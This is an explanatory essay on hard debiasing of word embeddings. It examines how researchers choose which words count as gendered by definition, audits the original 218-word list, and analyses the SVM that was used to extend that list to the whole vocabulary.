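# Choosing which words count as gendered by definition when debiasing word embeddings

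## Word embeddings, the gender direction and the need for a word list

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from the words occurring near that word in a large body of text. Programs that rank search results or process CVs use these vectors to represent word meaning. The vectors also reflect the gender associations of the text. For example, in an embedding trained on Google News articles, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". Debiasing an embedding means changing its vectors to weaken or remove such associations.

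Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, introduced hard debiasing, a method that removes gender from the vector of "nurse" but leaves it in the vector of "mother", because a mother is female by definition and a nurse is not. "Mother" is a gender-definitional word, one whose meaning includes a gender (the paper says "gender-specific"). "Nurse" is a gender-neutral word, but also a stereotyped one, because people and texts associate it with women. Before the method can be applied, someone has to sort the vocabulary into gender-definitional and gender-neutral words, and the Google News embedding has three million entries.

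### Words as vectors

Linguists noticed in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never seen the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves, will guess that it is a green vegetable, because "spinach" appears in the same contexts.

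The simplest way to represent a word numerically is to count the words that occur near it. In a corpus of Wikipedia text, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "computer" occurs near "cherry" twice and near "digital" 1,670 times. A word's row of counts is its vector. Word2vec, the software behind the Google News embedding, produces shorter vectors. It starts each word with random numbers, then repeatedly adjusts them so that the word's vector moves towards those of nearby words in the text and away from those of words drawn at random. The Google News embedding has 300 numbers per word, none of which has a clear meaning by itself. Each spelling gets a single vector, so the noun "man" and the verb "man" share one.

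To compare two words, a program multiplies their vectors number by number and adds up the products, which gives the dot product. Long vectors have large dot products merely because they are long, so the usual measure divides by both lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Using counts of three neighbouring words ("pie", "data" and "computer"), Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information". Bolukbasi and colleagues first rescaled every vector to length 1. The dot product of two such unit vectors equals their cosine.

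### Analogies by subtraction

Differences between vectors carry information too. In many embeddings,

man − woman ≈ king − queen

so that a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by computing king − man + woman and looking for the nearest word. How well this works depends on the test. GloVe, another common kind of embedding, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and under 30% in a larger one, according to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Where the pattern does appear, it does not rest on sentences that mention kings and queens together. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, list among its known properties that it survives the removal from the corpus of the word pairs that make up the relation.

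The same subtraction gave the 2016 paper its title, since in the Google News embedding man − woman is also close to computer programmer − homemaker. That result is weaker evidence of bias than its fame suggests, because analogy programs exclude the words in the question from their answers. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed this restriction in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" was "computer programmer". Without the restriction, the answer to "man is to king as woman is to what?" is likewise "king" rather than "queen".

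Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, conclude that the answer "homemaker" to "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" reflects word similarity and not gender bias. "Man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, against an average of 0.13 for random pairs, so subtracting one and adding the other hardly moves the starting point, and the answer is a word close to it. For example, "Man is to apple as woman is to what?" yields "apples". Similarity explains why the answer lies near "computer programmer", but leaves open why "homemaker" ranked above the other words nearby.

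The positions of the words in the embedding are better evidence, because measuring them involves no analogies and no excluded answers. Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) rate each occupation on a list as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions between "she" and "he" in the embedding.

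### Finding the gender direction

The lines from "he" to "she" and from "man" to "woman" are both candidates for a gender axis. Lines like these are not all parallel, because gender isn't the only thing that separates the words in each pair. "Man" can also mean people in general, serve as an exclamation ("oh man!") or act as a verb ("man the station"). "Grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, but "grandmother" has no matching use. Some pairs also carry associations of their own, and any finite body of text adds random variation.

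Zhang and colleagues compared ten common pairs and found that their difference vectors had an average cosine of 0.5 with one another. That is very high for an embedding, where random differences average zero, but the vectors are still far from parallel. On one measure, "surgeon" counted as male with the she–he pair and as female with the woman–man pair. When they measured position along each pair's line, only about a quarter of 320 professions stayed on the same side for all ten pairs.

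Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore pooled ten defining pairs. For each pair, their program subtracts the midpoint of the two vectors from both. This leaves two centred vectors, each half the difference between the originals, with opposite signs. The program then analyses all twenty centred vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points spreads most. The result is the gender direction, a vector of length 1 written g.

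The paper describes running the analysis on the ten difference vectors, but the original program centres each pair instead, according to a comment in the source code of Responsibly, a Python library that reimplements the method. Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average of its inputs. The average of ten female-minus-male differences is roughly the gender direction, so centring each pair avoids removing what the analysis is meant to find.

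In Responsibly's run on the full Google News embedding, the first component accounts for 60.5% of the variation among the centred vectors and the second for 12.7%, so one line captures most of what the pairs share. A word's position on the line is its cosine with g. "She" is at 0.469 and "he" at −0.362, while "queen" is at 0.349 and "king" at −0.147. Researchers have since reported gender directions in large language models such as LLaMA 2. Lee and colleagues argue that any such claim is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place inside it, the definition of the feature and the test set.

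### Definition and stereotype on the same line

To check that their defining pairs matched what people mean by gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". From each set they kept the 50 female and 50 male words that workers suggested most often. They then used each pair as a simple classifier. With she–he, for instance, a word counts as female if its vector is closer to "she" than to "he".

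| Defining pair | Definitional words classified correctly | Stereotyped words classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues rightly took the high scores as a sign that the pairs capture the intuitive notion of gender. But the pairs score almost as well on stereotyped words as on definitional ones. She–he gets 92 of the 100 definitional words right and 89 of the 100 stereotyped ones, and two of the pairs do better on stereotypes than on definitions. "Waitress" and "sewing" both come out female, and the results don't show that the first is female by definition and the second by stereotype.

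Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, separate lexical gender, which is part of what a word like "father" means, from social gender, the roles and traits that people attach to men and women. The gender direction mixes the two because word2vec learns a word's vector only from the words that appear near it, and a word can appear near female words for either reason.

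### Measuring direct bias

The measure of bias in the 2016 paper already depends on having sorted the words. Direct bias is the average strength of the link between gender-neutral words and the gender direction:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) · Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over every word w in N

Here N is the set of gender-neutral words and |N| is their number. Taking the absolute value of the cosine keeps female-leaning and male-leaning words from cancelling out. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any nonzero cosine with g counts as 1, however small, which might suit a college admissions system where even a slight preference is unacceptable. At c = 1, the measure is a plain average of the absolute cosines. With c = 1 and N made up of 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direct bias of 0.08. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about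 0.046 with any fixed direction, so the occupations as a group align with g more than chance would predict, but not dramatically more.

Everything in the formula is arithmetic except the choice of N. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe its members as words that "should be gender-neutral for the application in question", and an embedding can't determine which words should be neutral. If N contained "businesswoman", the formula would count the word's meaning as bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues left out such occupations when they ranked the most female and most male ones.

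A cut-off that treats words far out on the gender direction as definitional and words near the middle as neutral cannot replace the judgement, because some definitional words lie near the middle. In Responsibly's run, direct bias, which is an average distance from zero, is 0.073, but "men" is at −0.055 and "boys" at −0.020, both closer to zero than that average. Bolukbasi and colleagues found "male" on the female side of zero, and guessed that phrases such as "male nurse" might be responsible.

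### Why debiasing needs a list

Bolukbasi and colleagues worried about the effects of using these vectors in other software. They imagined a search for a computer science PhD student that returns two nearly identical student pages, one for a John and one for a Mary. Because the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, the search engine could rank John's page above Mary's. Jurafsky and Martin call this kind of outcome an allocational harm, in which a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly between groups.

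The 2016 paper gives debiasing four aims. To reduce bias, gender-neutral words such as "nurse" should end up equally far from "he" and "she", and gender should stop affecting the links among neutral words, such as the one between "receptionist" and "softball". To preserve the embeddings' usefulness, words about football or fashion should keep their ordinary connections with each other, and definitional associations, such as the one between "man" and "father", should stay intact.

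These aims conflict if the program treats all words alike. If it removed the component along g from every vector, "nurse" would no longer lean towards "she", nor "doctor" towards "he". But "queen", "king", "mother", "father" and the pronouns themselves would also lose their gender components, and the analogy from man and king to woman and queen would lose the difference it depends on. Geometrically, "queen" is tied to "she" in the same way as "nurse" is. Removing the tie for "nurse" while keeping it for "queen" requires information about what the words mean, which hard debiasing takes from word lists.

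The repository that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues published with the paper keeps the lists in separate files. One holds the ten defining pairs, which fix the gender direction. Another holds the equality pairs, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which the procedure adjusts until they differ only in gender. Without that adjustment, "babysit" could remain closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because the pair also differs in ways other than gender. The gender-definitional words, which keep their gender, begin as a seed list of 218 words checked by hand. Some words, such as "she" and "he", are both in the defining pairs and on the gender-definitional list.

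Bolukbasi and colleagues listed only the words that are gendered by definition, because these are far fewer than the neutral ones, and treated the rest of the vocabulary as neutral. They did most of their work on a selection of 26,377 words. The list contains 218 of these, which leaves 26,159 to neutralise, including any gendered words missing from the list.

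## Deciding what makes a word gendered by definition

English speakers agree that "mother" is female by definition and that "table" has no gender, but they disagree about "actor", "beard", "menopause" and "diva". Hard debiasing neutralises every word missing from the gender-definitional list, so whoever builds the list needs a criterion for deciding these cases.

### Kinds of gender

Cao and Daumé (2019) distinguish four kinds of gender in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*. The gender direction mixes two of them, lexical and social gender. A word has its lexical gender whether or not it refers to anyone. "Every son loves his parents" isn't about any particular son, yet most speakers say "his" because "son" is masculine. "Mother" and "Mrs." are lexically feminine.

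A word has referential gender only when a speaker uses it to refer to a particular person and it expresses that person's gender, as "she" and "he" do. "Policeman" has it when the speaker means a certain man, but not in a general remark about what every policeman should do. Grammatical gender sorts nouns by the forms that other words take beside them, such as "der" and "die" in German, and linguists generally hold that English has none. Because of social gender, someone who hears "My cousin is a librarian" may picture a woman, although neither noun is feminine.

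A gender-definitional word has masculine or feminine lexical gender. Bartl and Leavy (2022) point out in *Inferring Gender* that English seldom marks lexical gender in the spelling, apart from endings such as "-man" and "-ess". Researchers often ignore the difference between gender in language and gender in society. In a random sample of papers on language processing, Cao and Daumé found 27 that dealt with both, only three of which distinguished them.

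### Four possible tests

Lexical gender is a matter of meaning, and a list-builder still needs some way to tell what belongs to a word's meaning. There are at least four candidates:

- Dictionary test: the word's definition names a gender.
- Pronoun test: speakers accept only "he" or only "she" for the person described.
- Trait test: only one sex can have the trait in question.
- Headcount test: nearly all the people described are of one gender.

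All four count "mother" as gendered, at least as most speakers use the word. They disagree about many others.

| Word | Dictionary | Pronoun | Trait | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| businessman | neutral | gendered | neutral | gendered |
| nurse | gendered | neutral | neutral | gendered |
| beard | gendered | does not apply | neutral | gendered |
| menopause | gendered | does not apply | gendered | gendered |
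| crew | gendered | neutral | neutral | neutral |

The dictionary test looks the most objective, and Bolukbasi and colleagues started with it, using WordNet, a database of English words and definitions. But a definition can mention gender even when the word isn't specific to one gender. The definition of "mating" mentions a male and a female, and one definition of "crew" is "the team of men manning a racing shell", though women row too. Bartl and Leavy found that definitions can also omit gender for gendered words, such as "pope", probably because lexicographers assume readers know popes are men, and "landlord", which once covered women as well. WordNet defines a businessman as "a person engaged in commercial or industrial business", which Bartl and Leavy call outdated because "businesswoman" and "business person" are now common and "businessman" has come to mean a man.

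The pronoun test comes closest to lexical gender because it works even when a noun refers to nobody in particular, as in "Every stuntman needs to rehearse his stunts." But it must be based on which pronouns speakers would accept, not which they use most. Earlier programs estimated a noun's gender from the pronouns near it in text. Bartl and Leavy object that such a program may label "nurse" feminine just because most nurses are women. The test also doesn't apply to words that don't describe people or animals, such as "womb", "monastery" and "menopause".

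The trait test, which is based on bodies and abilities, excludes too many words. If the trait is the job, "waitress" would count as neutral, because men can also wait on tables. The headcount test is the least suitable for debiasing. Under it, "nurse" counts as gendered because most nurses are women, which is the same imbalance that makes the word stereotyped. Its results would also change whenever the workforce did.

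The pronoun test is therefore the best of the four for words that describe people, but labelling them still takes judgement. When members of Bartl and Leavy's team labelled 515 nouns from Wikipedia as masculine, feminine or neutral, their agreement was about 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. That is high, but they were colleagues working with a shared definition.

### Borderline words

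Some words are strongly linked to one gender but have known exceptions. Bolukbasi and colleagues give "beard" (there are bearded women), "estrogen" (men have small amounts of it) and "rabbi" (Reform Jewish congregations recognise female rabbis). Their list includes "beard" and "estrogen" but not "rabbi". *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020), which presents a later debiasing method, also keeps the gender of "beard", on the grounds that gender is important to the word's meaning. This is a looser standard than lexical gender, because "beard" still applies when a woman has one, while a female king is called a queen.

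Words with several senses cause a different problem. An embedding has one vector per spelling, so the decision about whether a word is gendered covers every sense. Nursing as a profession is neutral, but Bolukbasi and colleagues regard nursing a baby as something only women do. A colt is a young male horse or a brand of pistol. "Master" once meant a man in charge of servants or a household, and now also means an academic degree or anyone with great skill. Either choice will make the vector wrong for some uses. The best option is usually to go by the most common sense in the text the program will process, which for "nursing" could differ between a jobs website and a parenting forum.

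Former generics are masculine words that speakers once used for everyone, and their meanings have since changed in different ways. "Businessman" has narrowed to men, while "actor" now covers women too. Bartl and Leavy left the pair "actor" and "actress" out of their reference list for that reason. Cao and Daumé treat "actress" as lexically feminine and say that "actor" may be masculine only socially, or also lexically in some varieties of English. "Chairman" is closer to "businessman". In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) pair it with "chairwoman" as an example of factual gender, alongside "king" and "queen".

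Researchers still disagree about these words. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) uses a list of 21 female and 21 male terms, with "actor" and "hero" among the male ones. The masculine list in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) has a group of occupations ending in "-boy", including "cowboy", "busboy" and "bellboy". A spelling rule like this is easy to apply, but it can't show whether speakers still hear the ending as masculine.

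Whether anatomical and medical terms are gendered depends on whether gender means sex. On the trait test, "menopause", "testes" and "prostate cancer" are gendered. Bartl and Leavy classify "menopause" and "testes" as neutral, arguing for "menopause" that not everyone who stops menstruating is a woman. Bolukbasi and colleagues put "menopause" and "prostate cancer" on their list of gendered words, and counted "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer" as an appropriate analogy that debiasing should preserve.

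In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted clothing words as neutral because people of every gender wear any given type, even though WordNet defines a vest as an undergarment for men. Yet they gave "menswear" as an example of a word gendered by definition. The two decisions can be reconciled, since "menswear" specifies the intended wearer and "vest" only a garment. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* treats garments differently and keeps the gender of "bikini".

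The hardest words to classify are those that combine a lexical gender with a stereotype. "Housewife" means a woman but also carries an expectation about who does the housework. "Witch" and "diva" are female terms with unflattering associations that "wizard" and "star" lack. A list can only keep or remove the whole gender component of such a word.

All three words are on the 2016 list, and there is some evidence that leaving such words gendered preserves stereotypes. After hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten crowd workers judge each of 150 pairs that the program generated as analogies to "she" and "he". At least six workers called nine of the pairs stereotyped, and all nine include a word from the list. Eight workers objected to "hostess" and "bartender", seven to "diva" and "superstar", seven to "witches" and "vampires", and six to "maid" and "housekeeper". This pattern is almost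 unavoidable, because two neutralised words no longer differ along the gender direction and so can't form a she–he analogy. Still, the stereotypes that workers noticed all involved words that someone had chosen to leave gendered.

### When in doubt, neutral

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted any word whose status was in doubt as neutral. They say they chose this strict standard with web search in mind. They also call the choice of words "subjective" and say it should ideally fit the application.

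The rule covers what to do with a doubtful word, but not how much doubt is enough. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues described exceptions for "beard" and "estrogen" but still listed both words as gendered by definition. Applied consistently, the rule would have removed those two words from the list, and probably much of the medical vocabulary.

Whether neutral is the safer default depends on which of two mistakes does more harm. A neutral word put on the gendered list by mistake keeps any gender association it picked up from the text, while debiasing removes part of the meaning of a gendered word that is left off.

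The 2016 rule makes sense for a search engine, where the first mistake is usually worse. If "programmer" kept its lean towards "he", a search engine could rank a woman's page below a man's in the kind of search that Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined. Removing the gender from "councilwoman" would make the vectors less useful for separating councilwomen from councilmen. But search engines combine vectors with other methods, and one that also matches the exact words of a query could still find the right pages.

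A CV screener is a harder case, because even a correct entry can do damage. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested this by training a neural network to predict people's occupations from about 397,000 online biographies covering 28 occupations. For each occupation, they compared the shares of women and men whom the network classified correctly, then averaged the gaps. They also used a second program to predict each person's gender from the network's internal summary of the text.

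| Word vectors | Occupations correct | Average gap between women and men | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Original, with gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Hard-debiased, definitional words left gendered | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Gender removed from every word | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the network less fair than the original vectors did. Prost and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noise from neutral words, which make up about 95% of the words in a biography. In the original embedding, these words have small, erratic gender components that partly obscure the clear signal from words such as "she" and "his". Hard debiasing removes those components but leaves the signal. Removing gender from every word, including the pronouns, gave the smallest fairness gap with almost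 no loss of accuracy.

The best gender-definitional list for this task is therefore an empty one. The effect may be weaker for real CVs, which contain fewer pronouns than biographies do. Removing gender from every vector also didn't hide gender completely. The second program still guessed it correctly 66% of the time, compared with about 54% for always naming the more common gender.

In a medical system, both mistakes can hurt patients. A program that has lost the link between "ovarian cancer" and "she" may miss a connection that holds for most patients with the disease. A program that keeps the link may make errors about a trans man who has ovaries. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) reports examples of the second mistake collected from non-binary people. In one, an insurer's program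 rejects a claim because the diagnosis doesn't match the patient's pronouns. In another, a translation program uses masculine terms for a non-binary patient who could be pregnant, so nobody asks about pregnancy before prescribing a drug.

These cases are hypothetical, but they suggest that neither default is safe in medicine. It would be better to record a patient's anatomy and medical history separately than to have a program infer them from "she" or "he".

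### Keeping associations that are useful

One argument against treating words as neutral by default is that their gender associations are informative. More men than women work as programmers, so a vector that places "computer programmer" nearer to "he" reflects a real statistic. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that this could be useful in special cases, where someone might use the original embedding. They reply that programs can amplify stereotypes and discriminate, so developers should "err on the side of neutrality".

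That reply is right for most uses, also because a developer who needs to know how many programmers are women can look up employment figures, which have a date and a source. The gender association in a word vector has neither, and it mixes the share of women in a job with everything else that newspapers wrote about them. It is also a poor basis for judging an individual, which is what a CV screener does.

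A better argument, about lexical gender itself, is that debiasing should preserve gender information that doesn't discriminate. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) make it in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, where they separate feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotyped words for that purpose. Limisiewicz and colleagues make the same case for language models. A model needs the meaning of "woman" to answer "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?", and a chatbot should keep using the pronouns a user has given. They want the model to predict "he" after "The king laughed because", but not to strongly favor any pronoun after "The salesperson laughed because".

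None of these examples requires "nurse" to be female, so the position is compatible with counting doubtful words as neutral. But it conflicts with removing gender from every word, which worked best for the biographies. Classifying occupations doesn't require the information that a king is a man, but answering questions about history does.

### The objection to a two-gender list

A more basic objection is that the method builds a contested account of gender into the vectors. The gender direction has a female end and a male end, and the words on the list belong to one or the other. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) notes that most research on gender bias treats these categories as stable reference points.

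Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, direct the objection at the 2016 paper in particular. They draw on the philosopher Judith Butler's theory of gender performativity, which holds that people create and maintain gender through what they say and do. They argue that preserving the link between "he" and "prostate cancer" implies that someone with a prostate cannot be "she". It builds in what they call the folk understanding of gender, that there are exactly two genders, which follow from the body and never change. They add that this view can also harm women who aren't trans, for example by tying womanhood to the ability to become pregnant. "Pregnant" is one of the 21 female terms in the 2026 study of vision-language models.

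Hafner and colleagues tested how far 16 language models reflect this understanding by giving them openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and comparing the probabilities of endings such as "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary". All 16 favoured the conventional pairings of sex and gender, and larger models did so more strongly (a rank correlation of 0.89 between size and strength). Some models gave "genderqueer" or "genderfluid" a lower probability than random nouns such as "courthouse". The models also associated trans and non-binary people more with mental illnesses than with physical ones. Hafner and colleagues warn that a medical system could therefore misdiagnose a physical problem as a mental one.

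Nobody had applied the 2016 word lists to these models, so the audit shows what models learn from ordinary text but not how much a gender-definitional list adds.

Dev and colleagues found that English Wikipedia contained over 15 million uses of "he" and 4.8 million of "she", but only about 4,500 of "xe" and 7,400 of "ze", two pronouns that some non-binary people use. Most of the uses of "xe" and "ze" had other meanings, such as a company called Xe or the Polish word "ze". In vectors trained on this text, the nearest neighbours of "xe" included "gtx" and "py". Putting "xe" on a gender-definitional list would therefore protect from debiasing a vector that doesn't represent the pronoun.

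They also surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI. For each of three common language tasks, over 84% of respondents could think of undesirable outcomes for non-binary people. The main ones were misgendering, where a program uses the wrong gendered term for someone, and erasure, where it fails to recognise their gender. Because the sample was small and all but two respondents were white, the survey is better evidence of what kinds of harm occur than of how common they are.

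One reply to the objection is that lexical gender belongs to the word and not to the person, as Cao and Daumé stress. Listing "mother" as feminine therefore describes how English speakers use the word and doesn't settle who can be a mother. This is a good defence of listing "mother" and "king", but a poor one of listing "prostate cancer", which names a disease of an organ and doesn't specify the patient's gender. Taking anatomical and medical words off the list would meet that part of the objection without changing the method, and the 2016 rule on doubtful words already supports doing so. The debiased embedding would lose the analogy between ovarian and prostate cancer, but that analogy matters little outside tests of analogies.

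The two-ended gender direction comes from the text and would be there without any list, but the list determines which words keep their place on it. "They" is not on the 2016 list, so the method treats it like "table". This stops it from leaning towards "he" or "she", but it also means that the gender direction can't represent "they" as a pronoun for one person. A third list for non-binary terms would not solve the problem. Dev and colleagues report that treating all non-binary genders as one extra category is counterproductive and that people experience it as harmful, since these genders differ from one another and a person's gender can change over time.

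All of these lists would also leave in place hostile associations that have nothing to do with leaning male or female, because neutralising a word removes only its component along the gender direction. In the vectors that Dev and colleagues examined, for example, the words nearest to "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless".

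## Building the list and extending it to the whole vocabulary

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a dictionary to help them choose 218 gender-definitional words from a small part of the Google News vocabulary. They then trained a program on those words to find more in the rest of the vocabulary, which brought the total to 6,449. They mention no check of the 6,231 entries that the program added, which make up about 97% of the final list.

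### From three million entries to 218 words

The Google News embedding is case-sensitive, so "she", "She" and "SHE" are separate entries with their own vectors. It also includes names and phrases. To get a manageable vocabulary, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 50,000 most frequent entries and discarded any that contained a capital letter, a digit or punctuation, or had 20 or more characters. That left 26,377 words and short phrases.

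They looked these up in WordNet and searched the definitions for 14 words, in the singular or plural: "female", "male", "woman", "man", "girl", "boy", "sister", "brother", "daughter", "son", "grandmother", "grandfather", "wife" and "husband". If a word had several senses, they used the definition of the most common one. The search returned hundreds of candidates. They went through these by hand, kept the clearly gendered ones and dropped words like "mating".

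This saves a lot of reading, but the reader never sees a word whose definition contains none of the 14 terms. For example, McCrae, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Remedying Gender Bias in Open English Wordnet* (2025) that WordNet defined a policeman as "a member of a police force". That is probably why "policeman" isn't on the 2016 list.

By the same logic, "businessman" should be missing too, since WordNet describes a businessman as "a person", yet it is on the list. "She" and "herself" are also on the list, although WordNet covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Some entries must therefore have come from a step that the paper doesn't describe, so nobody can recreate the 218 words from the published description alone. Adding these entries was sensible, because a list of gendered words needs to include "she".

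### An audit of the 218 words

The list is mostly uncontroversial and consists largely of pronouns, family terms, titles and job words such as "spokesman" and "congresswoman". Seven entries are words for horses, including "filly" and "gelding", which makes sense for an embedding trained on news with racing results. About 30 entries, including "womb", "monastery", "dowry" and "fraternal", aren't words for people or animals.

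A few entries are hard to defend under any of the criteria for lexical gender. "Deer" and "lion" cover both sexes. "Feminism" is a political movement with male supporters, "viagra" is a drug and a "barbershop" is a shop. They probably became candidates through the dictionary search, since WordNet's definition of "deer" mentions the male's antlers and its definition of "barbershop" mentions men. That doesn't explain why the manual check kept them but removed "mating". The check also kept "beard" and "estrogen", despite the exceptions that Bolukbasi and colleagues themselves name.

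These entries affected the new analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues generated after debiasing, which included "she is to deer as he is to elk" and "she is to viagra as he is to cialis". Of these four words, only "deer" and "viagra" were on the list, so only they still had a gender component, which was enough to produce the analogies.

The omissions matter more than the odd inclusions, because there are more of them and they follow a pattern.

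| On the 218-word list | Not on the list |
|---|---|
| actress | actor |
| waitress | waiter |
| heroine | hero |
| goddess | god |
| matriarch | patriarch |
| baritone | soprano |
| guy | guys |
| feminism | feminist |

All eight missing words were in the working vocabulary, since they appear in the analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues generated from it. In the first five rows, the list includes the female word but not the male one. Linguists would call the female forms marked, because English uses the plain form, such as "actor", as the default and adds an ending to get "actress". Bolukbasi and colleagues mention this asymmetry in their review of earlier research, and their own list has it too.

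The asymmetry is reasonable for "actor", which now covers women, and arguably for "hero" and "god". But "patriarch" is as clearly male as "matriarch" is female. The pattern reverses for singing voices, where the list includes the male "baritone" but not the female "soprano". The only reason to treat "guy" and "guys" differently would be that "guys" can mean a mixed group, but that reason isn't in the paper.

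Checking every entry for a missing counterpart would have caught most of these cases. The supplement to *Based on Billions of Words on the Internet, People = Men* describes such a check. After human coders had rated a list of gender words, the researchers looked for words whose obvious other-gender counterpart was missing. They added seven words, including "schoolgirls", because "schoolboys" was already there. The check takes minutes, and whoever builds the list has to decide about "actor" rather than rely on a dictionary's wording.

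### How the classifier finds more words

Bolukbasi and colleagues classified the three million entries with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for sorting points into two classes. Doing this by hand, at two seconds per entry, would take one person about ten months of full-time work.

Each word is a point in a 300-dimensional space. The SVM fits a flat boundary between gendered and neutral words, like a straight line drawn between two groups of dots on paper. Many boundaries might separate the groups about equally well, so the SVM selects the one with the widest margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest points. A wider margin makes new points more likely to fall on the correct side.

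In symbols, the SVM gives a word with vector x the score u · x + b and classes the word as gendered if the score is above zero. In the standard version, training finds the vector u and the number b that minimise

½‖u‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(u · xᵢ + b))

Here xᵢ is the vector of the i-th training word, and yᵢ is 1 if that word is gendered and −1 if it is neutral. The first term favours a wide margin, whose width is 2/‖u‖. The second adds a penalty for every training word on the wrong side of the boundary or inside the margin. C sets the weight of the penalties, and Bolukbasi and colleagues left it at the default of 1.

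The SVM's direction u differs from the gender direction. "King" and "queen" lie on opposite sides of zero along the gender direction, but the SVM has to put both on the gendered side of its boundary. The SVM can only do this if gendered words have something else in common, presumably that they occur in passages about people and families.

The SVM's training examples were the 218 listed words, labelled gendered, and the other 26,159 words in the working vocabulary, labelled neutral. Gendered words missing from the list, such as "hero" and "patriarch", were therefore mislabelled as neutral. Because each word counted equally and neutral words outnumbered gendered ones by 120 to 1, the training also favoured classifying doubtful words as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues also followed this rule when they labelled words by hand.

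They then ran the trained SVM on the rest of the embedding, about 2.97 million entries, and added the 6,231 it classed as gendered. They kept their own labels for words in the working vocabulary, so "hero" stayed neutral regardless of its SVM score. The capitalised entry "Hero" was outside the working vocabulary, so its label came from the SVM.

### What the classifier's scores mean

Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the SVM has an accuracy "well over 99%", a balanced accuracy of 95.12% and an F-score of 0.627. The F-score looks mediocre next to the other two because gendered words are so rare.

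Only 218 of the 26,377 words, or 0.8%, are on the hand-made list. Labeling every word neutral would therefore be 99.2% accurate, so an accuracy above 99% is almost no evidence that the SVM can identify gendered words.

The F-score ignores the neutral words that the program correctly leaves alone. It combines precision (P), the share of the words it lists that belong there, with recall (R), the share of the gendered words that it finds:

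F = 2PR / (P + R)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of gendered words classified correctly and the percentage of neutral words classified correctly. It gives the 218 gendered words as much weight as the 26,159 neutral ones, so a program that labels every word neutral scores 50%.

The paper doesn't give precision and recall separately. The table below shows what the reported scores could mean, assuming in the second row that precision and recall are equal and in the third that the program does equally well on both classes.

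| Program | Gendered words found, of 218 | Neutral words listed by mistake | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every word neutral | 0 | 0 | 99.2% | 50% | 0 |
| Precision and recall of 0.627 | 137 | 81 | 99.4% | 81% | 0.63 |
| 95.12% correct in each class | 207 | 1,277 | 95.1% | 95.1% | 0.24 |

The third program finds nearly all the gendered words, but six of every seven words on its list are wrong. So a program can have a balanced accuracy of 95% and still produce a very bad list. The score does show that the vectors contain a good deal of information about which words are gendered by definition, which is what Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to test. For this test they gave the two classes equal weight and chose C again, so the balanced accuracy and the F-score come from slightly different SVMs.

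The F-score is the right measure for list-building. Under the assumption in the second row, the SVM misses more than a third of the gendered words, and more than a third of the words it lists are mistakes. The claim in the paper's abstract that neutral words are "linearly separable" from gendered ones is therefore too strong if it means that a flat boundary can reliably sort new words.

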